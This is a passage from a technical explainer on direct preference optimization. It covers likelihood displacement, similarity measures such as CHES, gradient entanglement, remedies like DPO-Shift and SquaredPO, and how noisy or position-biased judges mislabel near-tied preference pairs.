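| Start, $h = (-2, 1)$ | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0.693 |
| $h = (-3, 1)$ | 48.8% | 2.4% | 48.8% | 0.644 |
| $h = (-4, 1)$ | 11.9% | 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.598 |

The loss falls in every row, yet the model ends up answering "Yes". "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving the model from "Never" toward "No" also moves it toward "Yes".

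Token $i$'s logit changes in proportion to $W_i \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$, where $W_i$ is its unembedding. For No, this is $W_{\text{No}} \cdot W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{No}} \cdot W_{\text{Never}} = 37 - 38 = -1$, so the chosen token's logit falls. This happens because all three logits depend on the same hidden embedding. If training could adjust each logit separately, it would raise No's and lower Never's, and No would gain probability.

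### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues found the same behavior in real models. They used prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements the model has to agree or disagree with, and gave each prompt a one-token chosen answer and a one-token rejected answer. They first trained each model to give the chosen answers, then ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt. The table shows the chosen token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

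| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes and its variants, a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
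| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

The largest drop in a chosen response's probability was harmless: Llama-3-8B's probability of answering "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to the same word in lower case or with a leading space. The harmful drops occurred when the chosen and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes", and training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made it more likely to answer "No".

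Results were similar when the initial supervised training was skipped and when IPO, whose loss has a finite target, replaced DPO. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples or tokens, or the supervised stage. These factors may make displacement worse, but it can happen with a single training example, one-token responses and no supervised stage.

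Razin and colleagues' analysis of the one-token case matches the worked example. The chosen token loses more log probability when its unembedding has a larger dot product with the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one. The tokens that align best with this difference gain the most. Unembeddings tend to encode meaning, so subtracting two similar ones removes much of the meaning they share, and the remainder can point toward an unrelated or opposite meaning.

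### Measuring similarity inside the model

In longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too, because the model computes a new one before each token. Razin and colleagues analyze this case by treating every hidden embedding as something that training can adjust directly, which is a simplification. From the analysis they derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, run the model on the prompt and the chosen response, and add up the hidden embeddings from which it predicts each token of the response. Call the sum $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_l$. Then

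$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$$

where $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response. In words, the score is the overlap between the two responses minus the overlap of the chosen response with itself. A higher score predicts more displacement. The exact result gives each pair of token positions its own weight between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of these weights were positive in practice and set them all to 1.

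The formula has the same shape as the calculation for No and Never, where the overlap of 38 exceeded the self-overlap of 37. The CHES score is highest when $H_l$ points in the same direction as $H_w$ but is longer, so the most similar pair is not the one most likely to lower the chosen response's probability. Two identical responses score exactly zero, and DPO changes neither one's probability because the upward and downward pushes cancel. One-token answers to the same prompt also always score zero, since the model predicts both from the same hidden embedding, so the unembeddings, not CHES, explain the experiments with No and Never.

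To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked all the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from around the bottom, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the top. They ran DPO on each subset separately and measured how the log probability of its chosen responses changed. In every model they tried, the subsets' order by CHES score exactly matched their order by how much probability the chosen responses lost. Chosen responses in the low-scoring subsets gained probability. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and with IPO in place of DPO.

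They then ranked the pairs by two simpler measures, length-adjusted edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) and the dot product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted displacement, and the chosen responses gained probability on average in almost every subset.

CHES is therefore a good predictor, but part of its success may come from length. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback are positive, so a longer rejected response usually raises the score. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. They later used a length-adjusted version to filter data, but the percentile test used the plain score.

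### Where the explanations conflict

The result for edit distance contradicts an earlier explanation. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), Arka Pal and colleagues had seen chosen responses lose probability in datasets where the two responses in each pair differ by only a few edits. Both findings could be correct for their own data. Different models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so few of its pairs are likely to differ by just a token or two, and some of the closest matches may be duplicates that have no effect on training. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses are the single word "Female." But edit distance is clearly not a reliable general guide to which pairs cause displacement.

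Yuan and colleagues offer a broader account, which they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log probability and $g_l$ that of the rejected response's. After one small DPO step on a pair, the log probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

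where $C$ is a positive number. Everything depends on how the dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ compares with the two squared lengths. If it is smaller than both, the chosen response gains and the rejected one loses, as intended. If it lies between them, both responses move in the same direction: down if the rejected response has the longer gradient, and up if the chosen one does. At the start of the worked example, the squared lengths are 0.42 for No and 1.63 for Never, and the dot product is 0.53, so both fall.

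Both probabilities can also rise, which is a problem if the rejected response is unsafe. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, both log probabilities tended to rise in Mistral 7B and fall in Llama-3 8B. They often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which would explain why both probabilities so often fall together.

Yang and colleagues measured these quantities in a Llama 3-8B model on UltraFeedback's test set before preference training. The dot product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so the push against the rejected response usually also lowers the chosen one's probability to some extent. The dot product was smaller than the rejected response's squared length for 81.7% of pairs. For most of the remaining pairs, a training step on that pair alone would make the rejected response more likely.

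Gradient entanglement applies to any small step in any model, but it doesn't explain why two gradients overlap. Yuan and colleagues prove that, in simplified settings, the overlap grows as the responses share more tokens, which fits Pal and colleagues' observation. CHES is meant to predict the overlap from the hidden embeddings alone, which takes much less compute than calculating gradients for every pair.

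Ren and Sutherland (2024) propose a different mechanism, the squeezing effect, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Pushing down one output of a softmax raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose four outputs have probabilities of 90%, 5%, 4% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. A step of size 2 on the logits changes the probabilities to 98.2%, 1.0%, 0.8% and 0.02%. The most likely output gains probability, while the two middle outputs lose most of theirs even though training pushed down only the last one. If the chosen response is the one that started at 5%, it loses probability unless the upward push from its own label overcomes this effect.

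Ren and Sutherland show that the effect is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, as is often the case in datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from models other than the policy. In their experiments, every response they tracked lost probability during DPO, including variations on the chosen one. They suggest that the lost probability goes to outputs that were already likely, which may be why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

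However, the squeezing effect can't explain the one-word experiments. The chosen token in those experiments was already the most likely output, with a probability of up to 0.99, so squeezing should have helped it. When both responses are one token long, pushing the chosen token up and pushing the rejected token down have opposite side effects on the other logits, and these cancel. They no longer cancel once the responses diverge and the model is predicting from different text, so squeezing and similarity may both contribute in long responses. Ren and Sutherland consider Razin and colleagues' conclusions consistent with their own, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as two names for one phenomenon.

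The two mechanisms have different implications for how to collect responses. If squeezing is the main cause, sampling from the policy should help, because its own samples are rarely very unlikely. But a model may also represent its own samples more similarly. In a refusal experiment described in a later section, Razin and colleagues saw severe displacement with pairs sampled from the policy itself.

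Results also differ on whether training on one pair is enough to lower the chosen response's probability. When Kim and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair, the chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost it. Many chosen responses lost probability only when Kim and colleagues trained on a large batch, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses. Razin and colleagues found displacement when training on a single prompt, but they trained for longer, and several of their token pairs were near-synonyms. The formulas for gradient entanglement allow both results, since one pair causes displacement only if the gradients of its two responses overlap enough. Razin and colleagues also prove that training on more examples can lower the chosen response's probability further, even when the preferences in those examples have little in common with the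 original pair's.

### Similar responses and near-ties are different things

Displacement depends on how similar two responses are inside the model, not on how close their scores are. The judge's scores don't appear in the CHES formula or in the equations for gradient entanglement. The near-identical arithmetic solutions mentioned earlier may therefore have heavily overlapping gradients despite their wide score gap, while the gradients of the two tied answers about Mount Everest may overlap little.

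Researchers often conflate responses that are similar with responses that have close scores. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that pairs with a small score gap often cause likelihood displacement, and suggest that the cause is subtle differences between similar responses. They cite studies by Razin and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues for this, but those studies are about similar responses, not close scores.

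There seems to be no published comparison of CHES scores with judges' score gaps. The closest evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who compared the score gaps in UltraFeedback with the distance between the two responses according to BGE, a separate model that represents texts as lists of numbers. Pairs with smaller score gaps tended to be further apart, the opposite of what we would expect if near-ties were usually similar responses. Pang and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect a limitation of BGE, though it may also reflect the mix of models that wrote the responses. The check doesn't settle how CHES scores relate to score gaps, because BGE measures similarity of content independently of the model in training, whereas CHES depends on that model and on response length.

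Some evidence points to a link between near-ties and similar responses. In the refusal experiment, pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. A judge who cared only about refusal would call the same-type pairs ties. This suggests that near-ties and similar responses coincide more often when the judge's criterion is narrow and the responses come from one model than in a broad dataset such as UltraFeedback.

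*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a third definition of a close pair. It calls a pair "noisy" when the reference model's log probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3. This definition doesn't depend on the judge or on overlap in content, so two unrelated responses count as close if they happen to be about equally likely. When Chen and colleagues dropped these pairs and ran DPO on the rest, results improved for some models and got worse for others.

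### Holding up the chosen response

The most direct remedy is to add a supervised term to the loss, so that training also raises the log probability of the chosen response, as in SFT. DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed, is more selective. It subtracts a penalty from the implicit margin, but only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

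$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(m_\theta - \beta\lambda \max\big(0,\, -\log \rho_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If A's probability halves and B's falls to a quarter of its original value, the implicit margin still rises by 0.07, but the penalty is larger than that gain when $\lambda$ is above 1.

Pang and colleagues compared several remedies in Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

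| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7% |
| DPO | 9.4% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 4.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs selected by CHES | 6.2% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs selected by CHES | 8.1% |

Every remedy did worse than ordinary DPO, and the supervised term and DPO-Positive lost most of DPO's gain. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, in a paper that proposes a competing method, MixDPO. But it fits Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often benign when the goal is general helpfulness. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that DPO improves a model's output despite displacement. When the lost probability goes to responses better than both labeled ones, keeping the chosen response's probability up limits the improvement. In the refusal experiment, where the probability went to harmful answers,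 a supervised term prevented the damage, and filtering by CHES worked even better.

### Weakening the push against the rejected response

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log ratio by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - f\,\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

The loss no longer depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so shrinking both probabilities by the same factor increases the loss. In the formula for gradient entanglement, the chosen response's change becomes proportional to $\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - f\, g_w \cdot g_l$. At the start of the worked example, "No" would gain probability if $f$ were below about 0.8.

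Yang and colleagues prove that when the gradients overlap, a step that does more to raise the chosen response's probability does less to increase the contrast between the two responses. Their experiments showed the same tradeoff. Lowering $f$ from 0.95 to 0.5 made the chosen responses more likely, but the model ranked fewer test pairs correctly. With $f$ set to 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

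At $f = 0.95$, the perplexity of the chosen responses in the test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO, so the typical probability per token was about 22% instead of 5%. This shows that the method works as designed, but not that the model's own answers are better. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, the best version of DPO-Shift scored 6.74 on Llama 3-8B, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and 7.04 on Qwen 2-7B, compared with 6.88. Yang and colleagues tried 16 versions on each model. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen, so some of the improvement may come from picking the best of many runs.

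### Changing the penalty

DPO derives from a penalty on the ratio $t$ of a response's new probability to its old one. The penalty is based on $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$. This is where the 37% comes from. Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty can rule out this kind of displacement only if its lowest point is at $t = 1$ or above, though this doesn't guarantee success. Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces $t \log t$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. It works like DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, equal to the original $\beta$ divided by $t$. If the chosen response's probability halves, its $\beta$ doubles, which strengthens the pull back toward the reference model.

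They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for up to four passes over the data, then had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's.

| Passes over the data | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the collapse but barely improved on the original model. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead here and on AlpacaEval 2, where it won 29.6% of comparisons and SquaredPO won 29.2%. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

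Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO therefore helps most clearly when a model is trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset.

### Searching for changes that move both probabilities the right way

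Chen and colleagues don't use a preference loss on the pairs they call noisy. Their method, ComPO, makes many small random changes to the model's output layer and checks each one on a batch of pairs. A change passes only if it raises the average log probability of the chosen responses and lowers that of the rejected ones. A change that lowers both averages therefore fails, even if it widens the difference between them. ComPO then combines the results into a single update, but skips the update if too few changes passed.

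The main experiments used ordinary DPO on the non-noisy pairs, then 100 steps of ComPO on the noisy ones. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without noisy pairs | The same, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
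| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

The gains over ordinary DPO range from 1 to 3 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, three of the models stayed within half a point of their DPO scores, but Mistral-7B Instruct fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. In repeated trials on individual pairs, the chosen response never lost probability and the rejected one never gained any.

These results suggest that pairs with similar likelihoods contain information that DPO doesn't use well. They are weaker evidence about near-ties, because Chen and colleagues selected the pairs by the reference model's probabilities rather than the judge's scores. ComPO tries at least 1,600 random changes at every step, and Chen and colleagues used 30 GPUs to run it on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

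## How often is the label on a near-tied pair simply wrong?

The calculations so far assume that the judge's scores are correct and that A is slightly better than B. But every judge makes errors, and when two responses are nearly tied, a small error can reverse their order. DPO then trains the model to favor the worse response, just as strongly as it would have favored the better one under a correct label.

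### A judge with random error

A simple model treats each score $s_i$ as the response's true quality $q_i$ plus an independent random error $e_i$. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.5, so about two-thirds of scores fall within half a point of the true quality. The difference between two scores contains two errors, which gives it a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$, or about 0.71. If the better response leads by $d$ in true quality, the judge puts the two in the wrong order with probability

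$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| True difference in quality | Chance of the wrong order | Average quality lost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 8% | 0.08 |
| 2.0 | 0.2% | Under 0.01 |

The last column multiplies the chance of a reversal by the difference in quality. Wrong labels are most common on near-ties, but each one favors a response that is only slightly worse. The product is largest for pairs with a true difference of about half a point, which is close to the size of the judge's error. It leaves out other differences between the responses, such as length or tone, which the model also learns from a wrong label.

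Developers see only the score gap, which tends to exaggerate the true difference. Suppose the responses to a prompt vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the judge's error. On average, half of any score gap is then error. A pair with a score gap of 1.0 is in the wrong order 16% of the time, compared with 8% for a pair whose true difference is 1.0. With a score gap of 0.1, the order is wrong 46% of the time. The same score gap is therefore less reliable when all the responses come from one model and are about equally good than when they come from a mix of strong and weak models.

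### Why the top score is usually too high

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favors responses with positive errors. If four responses all have a true quality of 8.5, the highest score will average about 9.0 and the lowest about 8.0. Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one then produces an average score gap of one point between equally good responses. With 16 responses, the highest score averages about 9.4.

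In the running example, suppose the true qualities of A, B, C and D are 8.6, 8.5, 8.4 and 3.0. If the judge scored them again, A would come top only 42% of the time, B 33% and C 25%. Top-versus-rest labeling would therefore pick the wrong winner more often than the right one. But D would almost never win, so the label on the pair of the winner and D would nearly always be correct.

Averaging repeated scores reduces reversals slowly, because the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. Cutting the reversal rate for A and B from 44% to 8% would take 100 independent scores of each response.

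### Asking people twice

One way to measure a judge's error is to ask for the same judgment again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

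These figures understate how often a single label is right, since either of the two judgments could be wrong. If each judgment independently matches the person's settled preference with probability $p$, two judgments agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Solving for $p$ gives an error rate of about 15% for "much better" and 29% for "slightly better". Both estimates are rough because they come from 46 and 29 comparisons. They may also be too high, since switching to "about the same" counted as a failure to agree.

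Agreement between different people also rises with the strength of the preference. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) compared individual raters with the other raters of the same pair in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The individual agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when the others had a weak preference and 100% when it was stronger. These figures can be this high because the comparison included only pairs on which the other raters all favored the same response, which excludes most contested pairs.

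Without that restriction, agreement is much lower. Annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) matched the original label of a preference dataset 59% of the time, close to the 63% that Yuntao Bai and colleagues reported for their own annotators. Both figures combine near-ties with clear-cut pairs.

### How steady are model judges?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran a similar test on two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared each of 29 pairs of good responses 50 times. The pairs were close, with an average gap of 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other when they scored the responses separately on a ten-point scale.

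On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the rate varied widely between questions. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight to ten of the questions, while on another eight, more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority. Many of the unstable questions had score gaps near zero. A majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time.

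An error of 0.5 points would reverse gaps this small 30% to 40% of the time, so these judges were more consistent than the model judge above. But repeating a judgment reveals only the errors that change between runs. The two judges agreed on 76% of the questions, and rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases that Yagubyan tested. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) likewise finds that a judge can become more stable across repeated calls but less stable across rewordings, or the reverse.

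The order of the two responses is another source of error. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges, including the leading models of April 2026. Qwen 3 8B favored one position 69% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was about 63%. Both models still scored above 0.95 on test–retest reliability, because they repeated the same biased verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least biased judge, chose each position almost exactly half the time.

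The order in which a judge sees two responses should matter most when they are nearly tied. If the judge in effect adds a fixed bonus to the response in one position, swapping the order changes the verdict only when the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society* (2025) tested this with a language model that compared pairs of scientific papers. The model's verdicts stayed the same after a swap more often when the papers' review scores were further apart, but the effect was weak.

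In small models, the instability can affect a large share of comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent 25.3% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

Even the direction of position bias varies between tests of the same model. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model's verdict depended on order in 329 comparisons of summaries, and in 273 of them it chose whichever response came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second response in 794 of its 908 order-dependent comparisons, although Norman and colleagues found little position bias in that model on a different benchmark. A developer therefore can't rely on published figures and has to test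 the judge in both orders on the task it will be used for.

Norman and colleagues also found that the judges agreed with human labels 79% to 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, excluding pairs that people called ties. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. If two outcomes were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A likely reason the measured kappas are lower is that they include the ties, on which judges and people often disagree. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, agreement ranged from 65% to 96%, so the best judges make few errors when there is a clear right answer.

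### When raters disagree without making a mistake

The error model assumes that each response has one true quality. *Diverging Preferences* challenges this assumption. It found that raters disagreed on 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref. In 11% of MultiPref pairs, raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

*Diverging Preferences* traces most of these conflicts to taste or unclear prompts. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements the researchers examined and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Factual errors and other faults in the responses, which some raters may have missed, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

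Collecting more ratings reduces random error, but it doesn't resolve real disagreement between users. If half of users want the long answer and half want the short one, either label is right for half of them. Training the model to prefer neither answer would treat this pair the same as one where users have no preference.

Model judges often miss disagreement among raters. On MultiPref, a language model named a winner about as often when raters disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on the winner (73.1%). It named a winner for 42.6% of the pairs that most raters called a tie.

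The researchers also tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores could identify pairs with strong disagreement. Ordinary reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models trained to predict a spread of ratings for each response did better, with the best scoring about 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Dropping pairs with small score gaps may therefore remove many near-ties but leave most of the contested pairs in the data.

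### Two corrections for wrong labels

The standard corrections assume that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, independently of the others. The DPO loss on a pair with implicit margin $m$ is $L(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$, and with the opposite label it would be $L(-m)$.

Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, mixes the two:

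$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

The gradient weight becomes $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which reaches zero when $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or about 2.2 for an error rate of 10%. Above that margin the weight is negative, so training pushes the margin back down. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) points out that the smoothed loss is biased, because its average over random flips does not equal the loss on the correct labels.

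Their own loss, robust DPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, let $m$ be the implicit margin in the correct direction. A flipped label, which occurs with probability $\varepsilon$, replaces $m$ with $-m$. The average loss is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(m) - \varepsilon L(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(-m) - \varepsilon L(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(m)$$

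The $L(-m)$ terms cancel. What remains in the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ times $L(m)$, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$.

Robust DPO's gradient weight is $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is larger than DPO's for every pair, including the mislabeled ones. The method relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that it needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 25 times at 40%, and about 70 times at 44%, the rate for A and B.

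The cancellation also requires many similar pairs whose errors average out. If a pair has one fixed label and the model can memorize it, the robust loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. Robust DPO is therefore worse than ordinary DPO for a memorized near-tie, because ordinary DPO's gradient shrinks toward zero as the margin grows.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested both corrections by training GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels at random and scored how positive the reviews were, with a best score of about 1. Robust DPO reached 0.99 after 1,000 training steps, the same as DPO with clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. The test left out the closest pairs, because the researchers had first dropped every pair with a reward gap of 0.1 or less. They also spread the errors evenly over the remaining pairs, as robust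 DPO assumes.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed error rate of 10%, the differences were smaller. Robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its SFT version by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

### One error rate for every pair

In the judge-error model, labeling errors are concentrated in the near-ties. Suppose half of a dataset is clear-cut pairs, all labeled correctly, and the other half is near-ties, 44% of them labeled wrong. The overall error rate is 22%, so a developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.22.

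For a group of pairs whose actual error rate is $e$, the same calculation as before gives an average robust loss of

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon-e)\,L(m) + (e-\varepsilon)\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This is what ordinary DPO would give if the labels had an error rate of $(e-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The correction is exact only when $e = \varepsilon$, which holds for neither half of the data.

| | Clear-cut pairs | Near-ties |
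|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0% | 44% |
| Implicit margin that fits this error rate | No limit | 0.24 |
| Implicit margin that label smoothing aims for | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Effective error rate after robust DPO | −39% | 39% |

Label smoothing limits the model's confidence on the clear-cut pairs but still trains it to be five times too confident on the near-ties. Robust DPO leaves the near-ties almost as noisy as before. On the clear-cut pairs, the negative error rate makes the loss reward ever-larger margins even more strongly than ordinary DPO does. The two mistakes average to zero over the dataset, but the model learns both because they affect different pairs.

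Some evidence suggests that assuming one error rate for all pairs works poorly on real data. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which proposes treating each label as probably correct, flipped or tied instead, compared label smoothing with ordinary DPO on the binarized UltraFeedback. Across three models and seven sets of test prompts, smoothing won less than half of the time in 18 of the 21 comparisons. These results don't show that uneven errors were the cause, since smoothing also limits how far the model moves on correctly labeled pairs.

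### A test on medical images

Outside language, researchers can sometimes check a judge against the right answer. In *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline organs and bones in medical scans. For each scan, the model proposed up to 32 outlines. The judge, a second model trained on only a few labeled scans, scored each outline by how well it matched the judge's own. The researchers then used human-drawn outlines to identify which labels were wrong.

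Across eight combinations of dataset, starting model and judge, between 6.9% and 33.1% of the training pairs were in the wrong order. The top-scoring outline was often overrated. On chest X-rays, with a weak starting model and a weak judge, it was worse than the model's unmodified outline 22.2% of the time. A stronger judge cut this to 6.9%.

The table shows how four pairing rules performed with the weak judge on the X-rays. Scores measure overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect and the starting model scored 0.558. The first results column gives the test score at the best point in training, and the second gives the average validation score over the last six passes through the data.

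| Pairing rule | Best | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Top outline against the unmodified one | 0.599 | 0.503 |
| Top outline against a random lower one | 0.604 | 0.565 |
| Top outline against the first one below it by a set score gap | 0.604 | 0.582 |
| Random outline against a random lower one | 0.608 | 0.594 |

Requiring a minimum score gap reduced the late decline. Not favoring the top outline at all reduced it slightly more, but these two rules are too close to separate with three runs each. Choosing the top outline helps when the judge is good enough to identify it. With the stronger judge, the ranking reversed, and pairing the top outline with a random lower one reached 0.696 and held 0.679, compared with 0.673 and 0.642 for random pairs.

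Kalisch and colleagues attribute the late decline mainly to rare but large mistakes, where the judge misranked two outlines that differed over a wide area. Ordinary DPO gives such pairs more influence because more pixels differ. When they divided each pair's log-ratio difference by the share of the image on which the outlines disagreed, the late score rose from 0.565 to 0.619. Robust DPO scored 0.562, no better than ordinary DPO. One plausible reason is that the judge's errors came from what it had failed to learn about anatomy, so they recurred in similar scans instead of occurring at random.

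## Which incidental features do near-tied labels teach?

Two responses that are about equally good may still differ in length, tone, formatting or how much they agree with the user. In the Ninette de Valois pair described earlier, the clearest difference was that one response stated a confidence of 95%, and the dataset labels that response as chosen. One such label does little harm, but if a judge tends to favor confident answers, it will label them as chosen in many near-ties, and DPO will reward confidence as if it were quality. Confidence would then be a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the labels in training but doesn't make a response better.

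### A judge that leans toward length

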